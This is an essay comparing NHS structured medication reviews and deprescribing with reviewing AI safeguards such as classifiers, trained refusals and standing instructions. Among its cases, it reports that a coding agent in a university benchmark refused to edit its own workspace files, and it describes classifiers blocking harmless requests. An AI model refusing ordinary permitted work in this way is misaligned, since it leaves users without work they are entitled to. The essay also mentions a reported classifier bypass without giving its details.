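# Medication review as a model for removing unneeded AI safeguards

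## What a medication review is, and what would be reviewed in an AI system

A medication review is an appointment at which a clinician goes through everything a patient takes and agrees with the patient what to continue, change or stop. Doctors and pharmacists call stopping medicines in this way deprescribing. Starting a medicine is easier than stopping one, so a person who has had several illnesses over decades can end up with a long list of medicines that nobody has reviewed in full for years.

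AI companies also add protections one at a time. They train a chatbot to refuse certain requests, put filters around it and give it instructions that apply in every conversation. They add each safeguard to address a particular worry, and some safeguards may remain after the worry no longer applies. Medication review is a possible model for finding and removing those safeguards while keeping the ones that still protect people.

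### How a patient comes to take ten medicines

An invented patient, a woman of 84, takes a calcium-channel blocker for high blood pressure. It made her ankles swell, so a doctor added a diuretic, which makes the body shed water. The diuretic lowered her potassium, so she takes potassium tablets. Years ago she took an anti-inflammatory painkiller for her knee and a drug to protect her stomach from it. She gave up the painkiller but still takes the stomach drug. A hospital started her on a nitrate after one episode of chest pain, though no test ever found heart disease. Her GP prescribed an antidepressant when her husband died. She also takes a bone-strengthening drug now in its seventh year, a statin, a diabetes tablet first prescribed in her sixties and a thyroid hormone, which brings the total to ten drugs.

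No prescriber in this story did anything foolish. Every drug had an indication, the recorded reason for starting it. *Reducing Inappropriate Polypharmacy* (Scott, Hilmer and colleagues, 2015) gives the nitrate, the stomach protector and the antidepressant as typical examples of drugs that are continued after the reason has gone. The ankle-swelling sequence is called a prescribing cascade, in which a second medicine is given for what is really a side effect of the first. It is uncommon for any one patient but adds up across a population. *Appropriateness over Numbers* (Pstrągowski, Hachlica and Izbicki, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.2 million people starting this type of calcium-channel blocker, in which 1.4% went on to a diuretic in this way within a year, as did 2.3% of those aged 65 and over.

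*Good for you, good for us, good for everybody* (2021), the report of the National Overprescribing Review commissioned by the British government, attributes the failure to withdraw old drugs more to the system than to doctors. Experts write guidelines for one condition at a time and rarely explain when to stop a drug. Several clinicians prescribe for the same person from records that are not connected. Often nobody has written down the reason for a drug, and a GP hesitates to withdraw one that a specialist started for reasons the GP cannot see. Meanwhile, repeat prescriptions, which make up about three-quarters of all items, keep the old drugs going, and a practice can receive more than 200 repeat requests in a day. In England, the number of items dispensed per person doubled from 10 a year in 1996 to 20 in 2016. About 15% of people there take five or more medicines a day, and 7% take eight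 or more.

### Why the count is a poor guide

Polypharmacy means taking many medicines at once, commonly five or more, though that threshold is a convention. Pstrągowski and colleagues mention a review that found 138 definitions of polypharmacy and related terms, most of which gave only a number of medicines.

Scott and colleagues call the number of drugs the single most important predictor of harm, but one large study seems at first to contradict them. Appleton, Abel and Payne (2014), in *Cardiovascular polypharmacy is not associated with unplanned hospitalisation*, followed 180,815 Scottish adults for a year and counted emergency admissions for anything other than heart and circulatory disease. Of the people on five or six heart medicines, 6.4% had such an admission, against 3.5% of those on none. But people on many heart medicines are also older and sicker. Once Appleton and colleagues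 adjusted for age, deprivation, other illnesses and other medicines, the odds of admission were about a third lower for people on five or six heart medicines than for those on none (an odds ratio of 0.66). They suggest that a long list of heart medicines often reflects good care, because guidelines recommend these drugs in combination. The result is not enough to conclude that the drugs prevent other illnesses.

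In the same data, people on ten or more medicines of other kinds still had 2.85 times the odds of admission of people on none, after adjustment. The count is therefore a reasonable way to choose whom to review, but it is much less useful for deciding what to stop, because it gives a vitamin tablet and a strong sedative the same weight. In *Polypharmacy and medicines optimisation*, Duerden, Avery and Payne proposed a distinction, now used in British guidance, that can separate two people taking the same number of drugs. Polypharmacy is appropriate when the evidence supports each medicine for that person and someone has combined them properly. It is problematic when the medicines are inappropriate or the patient does not get the intended benefit.

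The remedy for the problematic sort is deprescribing, the planned and supervised reduction or stopping of a medicine whose harm or burden outweighs its benefit for the patient. Supervision is part of the definition, and *Antihypertensive Deprescribing in Older Adults* uses it to distinguish deprescribing from a patient stopping the tablets alone. A supervising clinician can choose tapering, which means reducing the dose in steps. Takhar and Nelson (2021), in *Deprescribing as a Patient Safety Strategy*, name opioids, benzodiazepines (sedatives) and beta blockers among the drugs that need it. Withdrawal effects (new problems caused by stopping) and relapse (the return of the illness the medicine was controlling) feel much the same to the patient, but the clinician can tell them apart.

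### One review, from invitation to follow-up

In England, the full form of medication review is the structured medication review, a scheduled review of all of a patient's medicines, made with the patient and usually led by a clinical pharmacist. NHS England defines it in *Structured medication reviews and medicines optimisation* (2021), its guidance for the networks of general practices that provide these reviews. Under that guidance, re-authorising repeat prescriptions does not count as a review, and neither does looking over a few drugs at a check-up for one condition, since a review has to consider everything the patient is taking or using.

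The 84-year-old woman would qualify, because people on ten or more medicines are among the groups that practices must identify. The practice invites her, verbally or in writing, to a conversation about all her medicines and whether they are working well for her. It advises her to bring them and to think about what she wants to ask. A relative or carer can support her. The appointment often lasts 30 minutes or more, much longer than an ordinary GP appointment. Some versions take longer still, and Pstrągowski and colleagues report that reviews in the OPERAM trial needed roughly 97 minutes of a doctor's and a pharmacist's time per patient.

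The pharmacist then goes through the list, checking what each medicine is for and whether the patient's record gives the reason. She also checks whether the medicine is still indicated, whether it is working, whether the patient still takes it or wants to, and whether the side effects are out of proportion to the benefit. The pharmacist also considers whether anything should be added, so a review can go well and still end with eleven medicines. The current edition, NHS England's *Network Contract DES Part A guidance clinical and support services section 8* (2026), still includes these questions.

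She and the pharmacist decide together. NHS England wants the decision to rest equally on the clinical evidence, the prescriber's experience and the patient's own values and circumstances, so they may stop a drug that seems clinically justified if she does not want it. Before she leaves, the pharmacist checks that she can explain or show how she will use her remaining medicines, records the plan, agrees how to monitor the changes and sets a date for the next review. The number of follow-up appointments depends on how complicated the case is. They matter partly because, as Takhar and Nelson point out, a patient who sees several clinicians can accumulate medicines again after a successful review.

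### The five steps

NHS England sets out what to ask and leaves the order of work fairly open. Scott and colleagues supply an order, in a protocol of five steps:

1. List every drug the patient takes and the reason for each. The list includes remedies bought without a prescription, and the clinician asks, without reproach, about prescribed drugs that the patient has stopped taking.
2. Gauge the patient's overall risk of harm from drugs, which determines how intensive the deprescribing should be. The number of drugs belongs here, together with such things as age over 80, poor memory, several prescribers and high-risk drugs.
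3. Weigh each drug's benefit, present and future, against its harm and burden. Published lists of rules that flag medicines likely to be unsuitable, known as explicit criteria, can help to find candidates; the best known are Beers and STOPP/START.
4. Rank the candidates for stopping. Drugs with the most harm and least benefit come first, with some allowance for how easy each is to stop and how willing the patient is.
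5. Withdraw one drug at a time, tapering where necessary, and monitor the patient. If two drugs stop together and she feels worse, nobody can tell which one she needed.

For the 84-year-old woman, the stomach protector and the nitrate look like early candidates for stopping, since neither has a current indication. The thyroid hormone would probably stay because it controls an active disease. If she stopped the potassium tablets but kept taking the diuretic, her potassium could fall again, so the tablets are less dispensable than they may seem. The cascade starts with the calcium-channel blocker, so the pharmacist has to ask first whether she still needs that drug or could manage on a lower dose or a substitute.

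Scott and colleagues also distinguish drugs that control an active disease or its symptoms from drugs that prevent a future event. A patient who stops a painkiller she still needs usually notices soon, but one who stops a statin feels no different, whether or not it was protecting her.

### The safeguards on an AI system

Here, an AI safeguard is any measure that limits what a deployed AI system will do or for whom. The systems considered are mainly the general-purpose models behind chatbots and "agents" that carry out tasks on a computer.

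Some safeguards are inside the model. A developer can train it to refuse certain requests, such as one for a nerve gas recipe. Others operate outside it. A filter usually relies on a classifier, a smaller AI system that flags requests or answers that fall under a restriction. It might catch instructions for making a virus more contagious that the main model had written. The company can then block the request or use a fallback, which means sending it to a less capable model. Standing instructions are text that the developer, or a business using the model, places before every conversation. A pharmacy's chatbot, for instance, might be instructed never to suggest a dose for a child. Access limits restrict who can use certain abilities, as when a company offers a model's full hacking ability only to security professionals whose identity it has checked. Monitoring mostly happens afterwards, when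 staff or software search records of use for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as one account assembling the parts of a cyberattack over a week.

A safeguard's "indication" is the risk it was added to reduce. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. This indication is hard to review because the tests had not shown that the models would give such help. The safeguard is therefore more like the statin than the painkiller, since a year without incidents would be expected if it worked but could also occur if it had never been needed. Better tests could settle the matter, but Bengio and colleagues also report that reliable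 testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

Safeguards could form cascades too. Suppose a filter on drug questions keeps blocking nurses, so the company adds a standing instruction to trust anyone who claims to be a clinician. People then start lying about their jobs, and the company adds monitoring for false claims. This cascade has the same structure as the swollen ankles example, and a reviewer who looked only at the monitoring would miss the filter that started it.

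### Two kinds of mistake

A safeguard produces a false positive when it blocks a harmless request and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It stops 95 harmful requests and misses 5, but it also blocks 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Whether this is justified depends on what the 95 could have led to. It probably isn't if they were requests for abusive language, but quite possibly is if they were about biological weapons.

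A developer can shift the balance between false positives and missed harmful requests by making the classifier stricter or laxer. Some developers deliberately leave a safety margin, setting the classifier to block requests that are probably harmless in case a few are harmful. The developer chose to accept the false positives inside this margin, and a reviewer needs to know this before treating them as faults.

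The 95 also overstates the classifier's contribution. If the model would have refused 90 of those requests without any filter, the classifier's marginal benefit is limited to the other 5. Marginal benefit here means the harm the classifier prevents beyond what the remaining safeguards would prevent without it.

### Putting the two side by side

The analogy with medication review is imperfect, most obviously because the people a safeguard inconveniences are often not the people it protects. It still carries over fairly directly as a way of organising a review of safeguards.

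| In a medication review | In a review of AI safeguards |
|---|---|
| Invite the patient and explain the purpose | Bring in users and the staff responsible for safety |
| List each drug and its indication | List each safeguard and the risk it was meant to reduce |
| Gauge the patient's overall risk of harm from drugs | Gauge how much the safeguards together obstruct legitimate use, and how dangerous a mistaken removal could be |
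| Weigh each drug's benefit against its harm and burden | Weigh each safeguard's marginal benefit against its false positives and its cost |
| Rank the candidates for stopping | Rank the candidates, starting with those that protect least, obstruct most and are easiest to restore |
| Withdraw one drug at a time, taper where needed, and monitor | Loosen one safeguard at a time by staged release, and watch for misuse |
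| Record the outcome and book a follow-up | Record the outcome and set the date of the next review |

Staged release means applying a change to a small share of use first, then expanding it if nothing goes wrong. It is only a loose match for tapering, because tapering gradually lowers one patient's dose, while staged release gives a few users the whole change at once. Gradually relaxing a classifier's strictness is closer to tapering.

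It is unclear whether any AI company already holds a scheduled review of this kind. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025, a document describing how a company plans to manage risks as it builds more capable models. A company that updates its framework is at least revisiting its earlier decisions. But a plan for future risks is not an inventory of every restriction now in force, with a reason and a review date for each, and the number of frameworks does not show how many companies keep such an inventory. NHS England's exclusions would be a fair test for any company that does. Under them, renewing the existing safeguards as a batch would not count as a review, and neither would looking only at the safeguards for a single risk.

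Bengio and colleagues also describe a dilemma for policymakers. They can entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, but leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Companies deciding on safeguards face much the same dilemma, and a fixed review date would let them act early with less risk of being stuck with a safeguard that doesn't work.

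## Deciding when to review, and listing what is in place and why

A GP practice cannot review every patient's medicines, so it needs a way of choosing whom to see and when. In England the binding rules are in a yearly contract for primary care networks, groups of practices that share staff such as pharmacists. Under NHS England's *Network Contract DES* (2026), which runs to March 2027, each network must use structured medication reviews for high-risk patients. The contract leaves the choice of patients to separate guidance, and in NHS England's *Network Contract DES 2026/27 Part A Guidance* (2026) there are six priority groups:

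- people in care homes
- people with learning disabilities
- people with complex and problematic polypharmacy, specifically those on ten or more medicines
- people on medicines that often feature in medication errors
- people with severe frailty, especially if they are isolated or housebound or have recently fallen or been in hospital
- people on medicines that can cause dependence or withdrawal symptoms, namely antidepressants, opioids, benzodiazepines, gabapentinoids (used for nerve pain and epilepsy) and Z-drugs (sleeping tablets)

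Since 2021, the list has gained a separate group for people with learning disabilities and added antidepressants to its last group. The 84-year-old woman now qualifies through both her ten medicines and her antidepressant. The pharmacist and the patient set the date of the next review at the end of each one, and no group has a fixed interval.

A review can also follow an event. In its 2021 guidance, NHS England told networks to look out for hospital admissions to which a patient's medicines might have contributed, and for concerns from patients, carers or professionals, including social care workers. Another trigger is a request for a monitored dosage system, a box that sorts tablets by day and time. This trigger is easy to miss because the box can seem like a solution, when it only makes a long list of medicines easier to manage and doesn't shorten it.

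The current guidance is shorter and omits these triggers, but triggers and priority groups are both worth using because they find different people. The woman has no complaints about her unneeded nitrate, so only a priority group would bring her in for review. A man of 50 who faints a week after starting his third medicine might not be in any priority group, so a trigger may be the only way he gets reviewed.

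### What pharmacists have time for

The 2021 guidance accepted that pharmacist capacity would limit how many reviews a network had to offer. Between September 2020 and June 2021, Madden, Mills and colleagues interviewed 20 pharmacists, who described a service quite unlike the official one (*Early implementation of the structured medication review in England*, 2022). The pharmacists did their reviews by telephone, often without warning the patient. One said he or she got ten minutes whether a patient took three medicines or 33. Those who worked to the suggested 30 minutes usually included preparation and writing up, which left 15 to 20 minutes for the conversation. Some relabelled a routine review as a structured one if the patient fit a priority group, and one who expected targets wanted to "wangle" as many as possible into the count.

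These were a few people's accounts of a new service during a pandemic, so they can't show what a typical review is like now. But the worry about capacity continued. In July 2024 the Royal Pharmaceutical Society warned that practices were moving pharmacists from structured reviews to other work, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmacists in primary care should be ‘enabled to prioritise’ structured medication reviews*. It also worried that the priority groups appeared only in non-contractual guidance, which busy practices might overlook. The groups are still in the guidance, although the 2026/27 contract refers to that guidance.

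However, The Pharmaceutical Journal found that the number of reviews rose by 15% in 2023/24, to 2.9 million, even though networks no longer had a financial incentive to prioritise them. The rise is hard to interpret because some pharmacists may still have been relabelling ordinary reviews, which would increase the total without giving any patient a longer conversation. The total also doesn't show whether the reviews went to the patients at highest risk.

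### When to review AI safeguards

An AI company could combine a schedule with events in the same way. These occasions seem worth writing into its rules:

- A calendar date for every safeguard. Without one, a filter against a kind of attack that has died out could stay in place for years, because nothing would ever draw attention to it.
- A new model. It may refuse by itself what a filter was there to catch, or it may be capable of much more harm if the filter fails.
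- A retrained classifier, since a change in what it catches also changes how much work is left for the other safeguards.
- A surge in complaints, or in requests for exemptions. An exemption is rather like the tablet box, in that it helps one customer live with the safeguards and leaves the list as long as before.
- New evidence on misuse, whether from the company's own monitoring or from an incident elsewhere.

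Most of these reasons for a review could lead to more protection as easily as less. Complaints need particular care because people whose harmless requests are blocked by a filter can complain, while the people it protects usually don't know it exists. A surge in complaints is therefore a good reason to hold a review, but weak evidence for what the review should conclude.

If a company gave a small team 400 safeguards to review in three months, the team would probably start relabelling quick checks as reviews, as some of the pharmacists did. The team would do better to review fewer safeguards properly, in an order loosely modelled on the NHS groups. It could start with the products that have the most safeguards and with filters that have a record of mistakes. It should also look early at safeguards that customers have built their own systems around, since these may be the hardest to withdraw.

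### The reviews that companies have already promised

Companies have already committed to some of this. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. One part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

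A company that signs up agrees to run light tests of its model at trigger points, which it can define by measures such as time, the computing power used in training or a change in who has access. It must also monitor the model after release and take serious incidents into account. It must carry out a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market and, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, before a significant update. The law firm BCLP says the company must also do an assessment at least every 12 months, or sooner if there is doubt that its safety framework is adequate or that the company is following it. Whenever the company changes the framework, it must record how and why, with a date and a version number.

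So the code already covers the calendar date, the new model and the evidence of misuse, but its examples of trigger points do not include complaints about harmless requests that a safeguard blocked. A bigger gap is that the full assessment can only add safeguards. The company identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again, and if they are, it can stop. Nobody has to ask whether the risk would still be acceptable with one safeguard fewer. The code's principles would support asking this, although they are not steps in the process. Signatories recognise in the opening principles that they should keep assessing whether their safeguards work, and the drafters encourage methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical work.

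Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes Risk Reports under its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The reports explain how its models' abilities, the likely threats and the safeguards in force fit together, and whether the benefits justify the risks. Version 3.0 of the policy committed the company to a report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Since April 2026, a trust that helps to govern the company has been able to request outside review of the reports, as Anthropic notes in its log of changes.

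This is more frequent than the European code requires, but the policy covers only catastrophic risks, not a chatbot's habit of refusing ordinary questions about painkillers. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic also promises "equally or more robust measures over time". Under that promise it can replace one classifier with a better one, but it can't let the overall protection decline. That seems reasonable for a danger of this size, and it makes the review similar to one of the woman's thyroid hormone, where the pharmacist may well adjust the dose but is unlikely to stop the drug.

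### Making the list

A reviewer needs to know everything that is in place, and official records are usually incomplete. Prescribing records, for example, leave out the supplements and complementary medicines that people buy without a prescription. Pstrągowski and colleagues cite a study of more than 15,000 older adults in Australia and the United States, 66% of whom had taken such a product in the previous month. In an American study that recorded what people had at home, supplements made up about 30% of all the pills. Both groups were healthier and better off than average, so the figures may not hold elsewhere. To find out what patients take, the pharmacist asks them to bring in all of it.

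Trained refusals pose a similar problem in an AI system. A reviewer can find and list a filter or a standing instruction because it exists as a file, but a refusal learned in training has no file of its own, and the model may have learned to refuse more than its developer intended. To list these refusals, the reviewer has to give the model a wide range of requests and note which ones it declines. Businesses that build on the model also add instructions the developer may never see.

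Each item then needs an entry with its indication, its owner, the date it was added and the evidence that it still works. Vanderbilt University Medical Center made an inventory of the alerts in its computer system, and a similar inventory would suit AI safeguards. The invented example below shows part of one for a pharmacy's chatbot.

| Safeguard | Indication | Owner | Added | Evidence that it still works |
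|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction never to suggest a dose for a child | A dose that is wrong for the child's weight | Chief pharmacist | March 2025 | In tests in September 2026, the chatbot suggested a dose in 12 of 200 conversations without the instruction and in none with it |
| Filter on questions about large quantities of painkillers | Self-harm | Safety team | June 2025 | None since launch |
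| Instruction to answer stock questions from staff in full | Staff complaints about the painkiller filter | Shop operations | August 2025 | Complaints stopped, but nobody has checked for misuse |
| Instruction never to mention grapefruit | Unknown | None | Before 2025 | None |

The owner should be a job rather than a named person, because people leave. The owner answers questions about the safeguard and takes part in any decision to remove it. The date shows which model the safeguard was designed for, and a safeguard that predates two changes of model deserves a closer look. Evidence is the hardest column to fill. The entry for children's doses is useful because someone ran the same tests with and without the instruction. A count of blocked requests would have been easier to get, but it would not have shown what the chatbot would have done without the instruction.

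### When nobody remembers the reason

Grapefruit interacts with some statins and not others. Perhaps the chatbot once told a customer that grapefruit was safe with a statin it interacts with, and somebody banned the whole subject without writing down why. A reviewer in a hurry would delete the instruction not to discuss grapefruit because it looks absurd.

The reviewer can recover much of this. They can look up when the instruction first appeared and what else happened that week, including complaints, incidents and other changes. Former staff may remember why it was added. If they don't, the reviewer can run a private copy of the chatbot without the instruction, ask it a few hundred questions about grapefruit and have a pharmacist mark the answers. If the current model gets them all right, the instruction becomes a reasonable candidate for removal, and the reviewer records the reason for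 removing it. If it gets some wrong, the reviewer has found an indication for the instruction, whether or not it was the original one.

It can be hard to tell from a list of prescriptions why a patient takes a drug. For *Characterising prescribing cascades in older community-dwelling adults attending general practice*, two reviewers checked the notes of Dutch patients whose prescriptions suggested that one drug was treating the side effects of another. Thirteen of the cases involved a calcium-channel blocker followed by a diuretic, the combination that the 84-year-old woman takes. In six of the 13, the doctor had started the diuretic for high blood pressure. Anyone who had only the list of drugs could have judged the diuretic unnecessary and stopped a treatment the patient needed.

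If no reason is recorded for a safeguard, somebody kept poor records, probably some time ago, but the safeguard may still be useful. Nobody can test whether it works, though, without knowing what it is supposed to prevent. The reviewer should mark the reason as unknown, assign someone to find it by a deadline, and leave the safeguard in place until then. If the deadline passes with no answer, the reviewer has to judge the safeguard by what it does now.

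### Swollen legs and the second prescription

A good entry also shows when one item exists because of another. The staff instruction in the table exists only because the painkiller filter was getting in the way. In medicine this would be called a prescribing cascade, and there is unusually good evidence on the kind the woman had, which began with swollen ankles.

Roughly 12% of people on these calcium-channel blockers get swollen legs, and the risk rises with the dose. The preferred remedy is to lower the dose or stop the drug, which usually reduces or clears the swelling. Some doctors instead prescribe a loop diuretic, a strong diuretic that can cause dehydration, kidney injury and falls.

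Vouri, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Magnitude of and Characteristics Associated With the Treatment of Calcium Channel Blocker–Induced…*, looked for this pattern in American insurance claims. Of 1,206,093 people without heart failure who had started a calcium-channel blocker, 55,818 had also started a loop diuretic within 360 days before or after. If the two prescriptions were unrelated, roughly as many people should have started the diuretic before the calcium-channel blocker as after it, but 19,210 started it before and 36,608 after. That gives a ratio of 1.91, or 1.87 after adjusting for changes over time in how often doctors prescribed each drug. The 1.4% that Pstrągowski and colleagues cite is the difference between the two groups, 17,398 people, as a share of everyone who started a calcium-channel blocker.

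Worsening blood pressure could also explain the pattern. Doctors tend to add diuretics late in treatment, so some people would start one after a calcium-channel blocker even without a side effect. Vouri and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with other common blood pressure drugs that don't make the legs swell, and got a ratio of 1.27. Worsening blood pressure probably accounts for part of the 1.87. But when they counted only diuretics started within 180 days, the ratio for the comparison drugs fell to 1.12, while the ratio for calcium-channel blockers was 1.88. The ratio for calcium-channel blockers was also higher for people who started on a high dose (2.20) than on a low one (1.61). A side effect would produce both results, which are hard to explain by a slow worsening of the disease. Pstrągowski and colleagues report similar ratios from the Netherlands (1.82) and Ireland (1.93).

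The method is much weaker at identifying individual patients. Pstrągowski and colleagues report that a check of the medical records behind one such signal confirmed the cascade in 35 of 64 patients (55%). In the Dutch record check, which covered several kinds of cascade, the reviewers confirmed only 6 of 21 and could not judge another 3 because of missing data. Some cascades are also deliberate. Some prescribers recorded that the drug had caused the swelling and added a diuretic anyway, sometimes just after lowering the drug's dose. A suspicious sequence is therefore a reason to check the patient's notes, where the pharmacist can expect to find a good explanation fairly often.

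When the cascade is real, the diuretic usually prompts the review, even though the calcium-channel blocker is the drug to reconsider. Reconsidering it is easier before anyone prescribes the diuretic. In *Pharmacy-led interventions to reverse and prevent prescribing cascades in primary care*, pharmacists contacted 37 people who had just started a calcium-channel blocker or another blood pressure drug. Six had symptoms that could have set off a cascade. Most needed no action, but one patient stopped the calcium-channel blocker because their blood pressure was fine, and another switched drugs. The study is far too small to show that such calls improve health, but the timing makes sense, since most of the extra diuretics in the American data appeared in the first four months. A company could likewise ask users about a new filter in its first weeks, before anyone has built a workaround.

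### Safeguards that accumulate

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company added a safeguard under considerable pressure in June 2026. Anthropic had released its Fable 5 model on June 9 with a larger safety margin than in any earlier launch, so its classifiers were already blocking many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to bypass some of these safeguards. When the US government learned of the report, it imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic trained an additional classifier, the government lifted the controls on June 30, and the model returned the next day.

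The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and a less capable model answers those instead. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. It promised to refine the classifier but set no date.

An accurate inventory entry would need to list two indications for the classifier. The first is the bypass, which the company described as minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws and the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. The second is the government's order, which kept the model out of use for more than two weeks. If the entry listed only the bypass, a reviewer in 2028 might conclude that the classifier had never been worth its false positives, and would not know to ask whether the government still cared about it. A reviewer who saw only the order might assume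 that the reason for the classifier had expired on June 30.

Safeguards have accumulated here, but this is not yet a cascade. The company added a safeguard because an existing one had let something through, much as a doctor adds a second blood pressure drug when the first does too little. It would become a cascade if the company wrote exemptions for frustrated programmers instead of changing the classifier. Refining the classifier, as the company has promised, is closer to lowering the dose of the calcium-channel blocker. In August 2026 it revised a different classifier, the one for biology.

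A true cascade occurred in a German university's test of AI agents. In *1GC-7RC*, Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026) had seven coding agents build and train small AI models, giving each agent five attempts at each of seven tasks. In early trials one agent, Claude Opus 4.7, sometimes treated the files in its own workspace as suspect code from a stranger and refused to edit them, so it could not do the task at all. The caution was misplaced here, though it is sensible with strangers' code. The researchers added an instruction making clear that the files were the agent's own to work on, and gave it to all seven agents to keep the comparison fair. Opus 4.7 still refused in one of its 35 attempts.

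Kampa and colleagues handled this about as well as they could. They recorded what they had added, why, when and for which model, which covers most of an inventory entry. They did not report how often the agent refused before the change, so we can't tell how much the instruction helped. They also had no access to the training or built-in settings that made the agent so cautious. A GP whose patient has side effects from a specialist's drug is in a similar position, but can phone the specialist.

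Many AI cascades probably cross from one organisation to another in this way. The developer's inventory would list the original caution but not the customer's instruction that offsets it, just as a pharmacist's records omit the remedy a patient buys for an upset stomach. If the next model is less suspicious of its own files, the instruction will no longer be needed, but anyone who copied it may keep using it. It could do harm if someone reuses it in a system where the files do come from strangers. A developer that corrects an over-cautious model should tell its customers exactly what changed, so they know which of their workarounds to review.

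## Weighing the harm and benefit of each item

Some items on a list hardly need weighing, such as the 84-year-old woman's stomach protector, which no longer has an indication. Her statin is harder to judge because its indication is still valid. The decision depends on how likely it is to help her and how soon.

### How many people must take a drug for one to benefit

The best recent evidence on statins in older people comes from STAREE, an Australian trial that gave 9,971 healthy people aged 70 or over either a statin or a placebo. Its main measure combined heart attacks, strokes, procedures to reopen the heart's arteries, and deaths from cardiovascular disease. After a median of 5.9 years, 6.0% of the statin group and 8.3% of the placebo group had had one of these events, according to the European Society of Cardiology (2026).

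The trial found a 30% reduction in risk. This is the relative benefit, and it would also be 30% if the risk had fallen from 1% to 0.7%. A patient needs to know the absolute benefit, which is the difference between the two risks. Dividing 1 by that difference gives the number needed to treat (NNT), the number of people who must take the drug for a given time so that one of them avoids an event.

Absolute risk reduction = risk without the drug − risk with the drug

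NNT = 1 ÷ absolute risk reduction

In STAREE the difference was 2.3 percentage points, which gives a number needed to treat (NNT) of 1 ÷ 0.023, or about 43. But The Medical Letter's *Statins for Primary Prevention in Older Adults* (2026) gives the published figure as 37. The two probably differ because the percentages ignore how long each person stayed in the trial. There were 15.5 events per 1,000 people per year on placebo and 10.9 on the statin. That difference of 4.6 a year adds up to 27 per 1,000 over 5.9 years, which is 1 in 37.

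The same data give an NNT of about 217 for a single year, so an NNT means little without its time period. It also depends on who takes the drug. The modelling study *Projections of incident atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease and incident type 2 diabetes* estimated that preventing one event required giving a statin to at least three times as many people aged 40 to 50 as people aged 71 to 75, because younger people have fewer heart attacks.

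The number needed to harm (NNH) works the same way for side effects, and here a high number is good.

NNH = 1 ÷ (risk of the harm with the drug − risk without it)

Statins slightly raise the risk of diabetes, so the modelling study divided the number of people treated for each extra case of diabetes (NNH) by the number treated for each cardiovascular event prevented (NNT). For people aged 71 to 75 the ratio was about 1.9, meaning nearly two cardiovascular events prevented for each extra case of diabetes. For people aged 40 to 50 it was just over 1 if statins raise the risk of diabetes by 11%, and below 0.5 if they raise it by 32%. The ratio gives a diagnosis of diabetes the same weight as a heart attack or a stroke, which many patients would not.

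### How long the benefit takes to arrive

A preventive drug doesn't help a patient who dies of something else before it has time to work. Guidelines therefore recommend comparing the patient's life expectancy with the drug's time to benefit. *Evaluation of Time to Benefit of Statins for the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Events* (Yourman et al., 2021) estimated the time to benefit of statins for people without known heart disease. The researchers pooled eight trials with 65,383 participants, fitted curves to the events in the treated and untreated groups, and calculated how long the gap between the curves took to reach a chosen size.

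Time to benefit = the time at which the absolute risk reduction first reaches a chosen threshold

Treatment took 0.8 years to prevent one event per 500 people, 1.3 years to prevent one per 200, and 2.5 years to prevent one per 100 (margin of error 1.7 to 3.4 years). The usual figure of 2.5 years therefore depends on someone's decision that 1 in 100 is the benefit worth waiting for. For a patient willing to take a tablet for a 1 in 500 chance of benefit, the time to benefit is 0.8 years.

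### The 84-year-old woman's statin

Suppose the woman has become frail. In *Lipid-lowering therapy for primary prevention of cardiovascular disease in adults*, Stephan, Zamperini and Cordeanu (2026) give a life expectancy of three to five years for an 85-year-old in average or poor health. They consider a net benefit unlikely for such a patient and advise concentrating on symptoms, even though her life expectancy is longer than 2.5 years and a simple comparison would favour keeping the statin.

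There are good reasons not to apply the comparison mechanically. The average age in Yourman and colleagues' trials ranged from 55 to 69. Life expectancy is an average, so many women with an expectancy of three years will die within two. A woman who lives for 2.5 years has had only about a 1 in 100 chance of being helped by the drug.

Stephan and colleagues also wrote before STAREE reported its results. If the yearly difference STAREE found applied to her and she lived another four years, her chance of avoiding an event by taking the tablets would be about 18 in 1,000. Of every 54 women like her, one would avoid an event and the other 53 would each take some 1,460 tablets without that benefit. It is doubtful that the difference applies to her, because STAREE's participants were healthy, had an average age of about 75 and, unlike her, did not have diabetes. Diabetes could increase her benefit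 by raising her risk of a heart attack, while frailty could reduce it by raising her risk of dying from something else.

She is also already taking the statin, and trials of starting a drug can't show what happens when someone stops. In a French trial summarised in Primary Care Notebook's *SAGA/SITE study*, researchers took 1,180 people aged 75 or over who were on a statin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke, and randomly assigned them to continue or stop. After three years, 7.2% of those who stopped had died, compared with 7.9% of those who continued.

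Stopping statins looks much more harmful in studies without random assignment. *Statin Discontinuation and Cardiovascular Events Among Older People in Denmark* found one extra cardiovascular event a year for every 112 people who stopped a preventive statin. Lin (2026), in *Discontinuing Statins for Primary Prevention in Older Adults*, cites a review of observational studies in which people who stopped died at nearly twice the rate of those who continued. Many of these people probably stopped because they were already very ill. Stopping statins is unlikely to have caused so many deaths, given that taking them made no difference to deaths in STAREE.

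The French trial avoids that problem, but Bryan Williams of the British Heart Foundation called it "only of modest size" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to discontinuation of statins for primary prevention*. If people who stopped lost exactly the benefit seen in STAREE, the 521 people in that group would have had about seven extra cardiovascular events, a difference that a trial of this size could easily miss.

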